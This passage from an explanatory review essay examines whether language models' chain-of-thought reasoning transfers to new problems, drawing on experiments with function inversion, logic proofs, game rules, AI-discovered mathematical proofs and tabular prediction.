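Suppose the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, and the output is 3142. The first digit of the input must be 3 or 8, the second 1 or 6, the third 4 or 9, and the fourth 2 or 7. Pang and Wang call working backwards like this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to try whole strings such as 0000 and 0001. Sixteen of the 10,000 four-digit strings are correct, so about one guess in 625 succeeds. For a ten-digit output, about one guess in ten million succeeds, while derivation still takes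 one short step per digit.

After training on 18 functions, the model solved about 90% of ordinary problems with six functions it had not seen, and used derivation 85% of the time. It had learned a sensible method that transferred to new functions. Pang and Wang then made the problems harder by asking for more solutions, lengthening the outputs, doing both, or using functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length.

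Asking the model for more solutions did little harm to its accuracy, which stayed above 80%. The model was capable of derivation, but on the three harder shifts it used this method less than half the time. Accuracy fell to 6% on the functions that change the length. In most failures, the model listed possible strings until it ran out of space.

Surprisingly, training on problems with only one solution helped. One such problem uses a function that adds 3 to each digit and drops any tens, so that 8 becomes 1. When these problems made up half the training data, the model used derivation almost twice as often on the shifted problems and was much more accurate. It was no better on ordinary problems, so a standard test would not have shown the improvement.

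Pang and Wang's explanation is that guessing is less rewarding when a problem has only one solution. With four digits, a random guess is right once in 10,000 attempts instead of once in 625. They also prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning credits each token according to how much it raises the chance of success. In the first example, working out that the input starts with 3 or 8 makes a random guess at the rest five times as likely to succeed, while ruling out a single four-digit string barely changes the odds. As this explanation predicts, the model also used derivation more when they gave it less room to reason or restricted the allowed digits.

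The original model's strategy could also be predicted from its internal activity before it had written anything about the function, which suggests that it sometimes chose a method without analysing the problem. With mixed training, prediction worked only after the model had gone through the function.

A model can choose the right strategy and still fail to solve the problem. When three quarters of the training problems had one solution, the model used derivation even more often than with the even mixture but was less accurate, partly because it made arithmetic mistakes. The evidence for wider transfer is also weak. On six mathematics benchmarks, the model with mixed training averaged 39.8%, against 35.9% for the original and 35.1% before any of this training. Most of the lead over the original comes from solving about seven more problems in three small sets of competition questions.

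### Long proofs and strange words

Writing out steps can help language models with one kind of new problem and hurt them with another. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) used 23 million statements of propositional logic, which joins simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies". They trained some models to write a proof before answering "true" or "false", and others to answer directly. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements needed longer ones.

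The proof-writing models usually did better on broad, shallow sets, which contain many different statements that need relatively few steps, but answering directly worked better on narrow, deep sets. The deepest set contains versions of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole), and their proofs can be extremely long. Direct answers were up to 50 percentage points more accurate on that set.

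The proof-writing models made fewer ordinary classification errors overall, but they often failed to finish deep problems. The direct models transferred well to longer problems of the same sort, which is surprising because long problems seem to need written steps most. The direct models may have recognised features that go with true statements in a narrow family, which would be discriminative reasoning.

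Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simpler task, with small networks and chains of symbols such as A → B → C. The network had to decide whether one symbol leads to another. One version answered immediately, and the other listed the whole chain first. When the number of separate chains doubled, the direct version's accuracy on longer distances fell to about a quarter, while the listing version's stayed the same. But doubling the network's width let the direct version learn chains twice as long, while the listing version could learn chains only 1.4 times as long. A longer list makes it harder for the network to pick out the relevant symbol.

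The logic models learned from ready-made proofs, so the result may not apply to models that develop their own reasoning through reinforcement learning. Tong and colleagues also checked the generated proofs and found that some correct answers came after invalid proofs, much as in the letter puzzles.

*Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy, M and colleagues, 2025) varies both the wording of problems and the number of reasoning steps. Each problem lists facts and rules, such as "Batman is kind" and "kind and generous imply helpful", and asks whether a conclusion follows. One test set uses ordinary words, and the other replaces them with random characters, so "kind" might become "a#d}". Both include chains of up to 11 steps, while the training set for the smaller models stops at seven.

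The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 50. BERT and BART are older, much smaller networks that classify the text without writing any reasoning.

| Model | Ordinary words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1, no built-in reasoning | 64 | 65 |
| BERT, trained on the task | 71 | 61 |
| BART, trained on the task | 74 | 55 |
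| Qwen3-1.7B, trained on the task | 73 | 53 |

GPT-5's result is hard to attribute to familiar wording, since random strings have no useful associations. Claude Opus 4.1, another reasoning model from the same year, lost most of its advantage when random strings replaced the words. Some of that drop may be due to answer format, because Roy and colleagues counted an answer as "no" if they still could not read it after several attempts.

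They argue that networks like BERT, which process the whole text at once, suit this kind of reasoning better than models that generate text word by word. The results from the small models only weakly support this. BERT was more accurate than Qwen3 on random characters, but the two were equally good at ranking true conclusions above false ones. BERT has a much clearer advantage in speed, taking about a sixth of a second per question, while GPT-5 took about a minute and a half.

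### Hidden rules in games

These logic problems state their rules. *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a NeurIPS paper, tested whether models could infer the rules from records of play. In a chess-like game, some pieces moved normally and others followed invented rules, such as moving any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically. Versions of poker, blackjack and a dice game also had invented rules. In the dice game, for example, a roll whose total is a prime number beats everything else.

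Most of the eight models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On the invented rules, the four reasoning models did worse than the four that answered without long reasoning. For one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55% to 65%, while their reasoning counterparts scored below 25%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, however. Jin and colleagues paired DeepSeek-V3 with a much smaller reasoning model, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and two other pairs also matched a company's main model with a smaller reasoning model. They also used GPT-4o, one of the models being compared, to grade whether each proposed rule was correct.

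The reasoning itself gives better evidence of what went wrong. In about half of the chess errors, the models did arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as the positions of pieces. In others, they generalised from too few moves or invented a rule that the record did not support. Jin and colleagues describe how such errors build up. If e is the distance between the model's current belief and the truth, then after each step

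new e = (1 − γα) × old e − γ × noise

where γ is how far the model revises its belief and α is how well the step addresses the real problem. With γ = 0.5 and no noise, a well-aimed step (α = 1) halves the error, while a misdirected one (α = −0.5) increases it by a quarter. They also argue that there is a best length of reasoning, beyond which accuracy falls. That doesn't follow from noise alone. If all steps are equally good on average, the expected squared error moves steadily towards a fixed level, so a best length requires the steps to change in quality or size along the way.

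The researchers gave the chain of thought more structure by telling the models to list the relevant pieces or cards, propose rules and test them on further cases. They also provided worked examples and set a limit of 1,000 tokens. Together these changes raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20% to 40%, and in most games the reasoning models then beat the others. Proposing possible rules and testing them against the record is generative reasoning in the wider sense, much like inverse planning. The original chains of thought often failed because they didn't do this carefully. The worked examples may also have given useful hints, so the added structure may not explain all of the improvement.

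### New mathematics

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The problem is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs. Erdős conjectured that for any positive δ, however small, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough. The disproof shows that for some fixed positive δ, there are arbitrarily large sets of points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs.

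In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem had been open since the late 1970s. It can be stated in terms of the permanent, a number calculated from a square table. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of a large table. The new proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent of an n × n table grows faster than any polynomial in n. An earlier result had established only that this number grows at least as fast as n² log log n. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson called that earlier result the most exciting to him personally.

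Nobody had solved these problems before, so the models can't have copied the solutions from their training data, and a chain of thought must be able to do more than repeat familiar solutions. These results are much stronger evidence about what language models can do than failures by small networks trained on two operations.

The unit distance model worked with ideas mathematicians had already explored, according to an essay published by the Mathematical Association of America. The essay describes the model's contribution as working from the assumption that Erdős was wrong and applying known approaches until it found a counterexample. Quanta Magazine also credits the model with bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and the mathematician Noga Alon, in a comment that OpenAI published, called its use of algebraic number theory elegant and clever. People make many discoveries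 by combining known methods in a new way, which the letter models failed to do.

Smithsonian Magazine reported that mathematicians used techniques similar to those in the model's construction to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. This suggests that the model didn't just happen on an isolated trick.

We can learn less from these successes about how the models reason. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the chain of thought instead of the original output. So outsiders can't examine how the model found the idea or how many failed approaches it tried. Even the full output might not show how the model reasoned, because the models in the letter and logic experiments often reached correct answers through incorrect steps.

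### Checkable answers and search

Mathematicians can check a proof no matter how it was found, either by reading it or by using a program such as Lean to verify each step against the rules of logic. The VP ≠ VNP proofs come with Lean versions. Search means generating many attempts and keeping one that works, which is practical only with a reliable check to identify it. If a model has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

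It is unclear how much search the unit distance result needed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the model as solving the problem in one shot, but the newsletter Natural20 notes that OpenAI did not disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #170* that Anthropic's model Mythos could also solve the problem, sometimes by a different argument. So the result was not a one-off, although whoever ran that test already knew a solution existed.

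Search alone could not have produced these proofs. Suppose a proof needs 100 good choices, with ten plausible options each time. Choosing at random would succeed once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, while a model that makes each good choice with probability 0.95 would succeed about once in 170. Search can make up for occasional mistakes, but only if the model is already good at picking promising steps in a problem nobody has solved. This is the best reason to think that the models' reasoning, and not just the checking, carries over to new problems.

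Checkable answers also help in training, because developers can reward correct solutions to millions of problems without relying on a fallible judge. But a correct answer doesn't show that the method behind it will work on other problems. Pang and Wang's model trained on automatically checked answers, and it still lost its best strategy when the problems changed.

The mathematical results also don't show how often models succeed. A proof is equally valuable whether it took one attempt or thousands, but someone who asks a model for legal or medical advice usually gets one answer and can't easily check it. For that person, the model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions matters more than the hardest problem it has solved.

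### Tables of numbers

Frontier models can also do badly on tasks that simple classifiers handle well. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (August 2026), Garnelo and Czarnecki gave Claude Opus 4.6 small tables of numbers in which only some rows had labels. The model had to predict the missing labels in a single response, without running code. Eight classical methods, including logistic regression, received the same data.

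Garnelo and Czarnecki first checked whether Claude had memorized the datasets. They removed every row of one class from the prompt and asked Claude to label those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt can't name a class it has never seen, so it should score zero, as all the classical methods did. Claude recovered the missing labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets, one about irises and one about breast cancer, so it must have memorized them in training. The researchers excluded the datasets Claude had memorized and those that no method could learn.

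On the 11 that remained, Claude scored about 0.42 on a scale where 0 means always choosing the commonest class and 1 matches the best classical method. Several obvious explanations turned out to be wrong:

- Claude could read the tables. When one of up to 60 columns contained the answer, it found and copied that column almost perfectly.
- Rounding the numbers made no difference.
- Asking for fewer predictions at a time did not help.
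- Moving the two classes further apart helped Claude only slightly, and far less than it helped logistic regression.

The number of columns did matter. Garnelo and Czarnecki replaced each table's columns with random mixtures of those columns, such as 0.3 times one plus 0.8 times another, and varied how many mixtures they used. The classical methods stayed level or improved as the number of columns grew. Claude was the only one of the nine to get worse, and with 16 or more columns it usually did no better than always choosing the most common class. The same thing happened when they started from two columns and added mixtures that contained no new information.

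With two columns, 91% of Claude's predictions matched those of a method that copies the label of the nearest example. With more columns, none of 252 versions of classical methods matched more than 65% of its predictions, so how Claude made them remains unknown.

The model's own explanations did not help much. The researchers asked it for the rule behind its predictions in 20 two-column tasks. In six tasks, both the predictions and the stated rule fitted the data. In four others, the predictions were largely right but the stated rule was wrong. In the remaining ten, neither fitted.

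Garnelo works for a company that builds a competing kind of model for tables. Most of the experiments used one language model. A model with tools could write and run a classical classifier, but this study did not test that. *VRLLM* (2026), a November paper on classifying transactions, reports that newer models are improving. GPT-6 Astra ranked transactions much better than earlier language models did, without any training on the task, but every frontier model still scored zero on the stricter measure that the researchers compared with production requirements.
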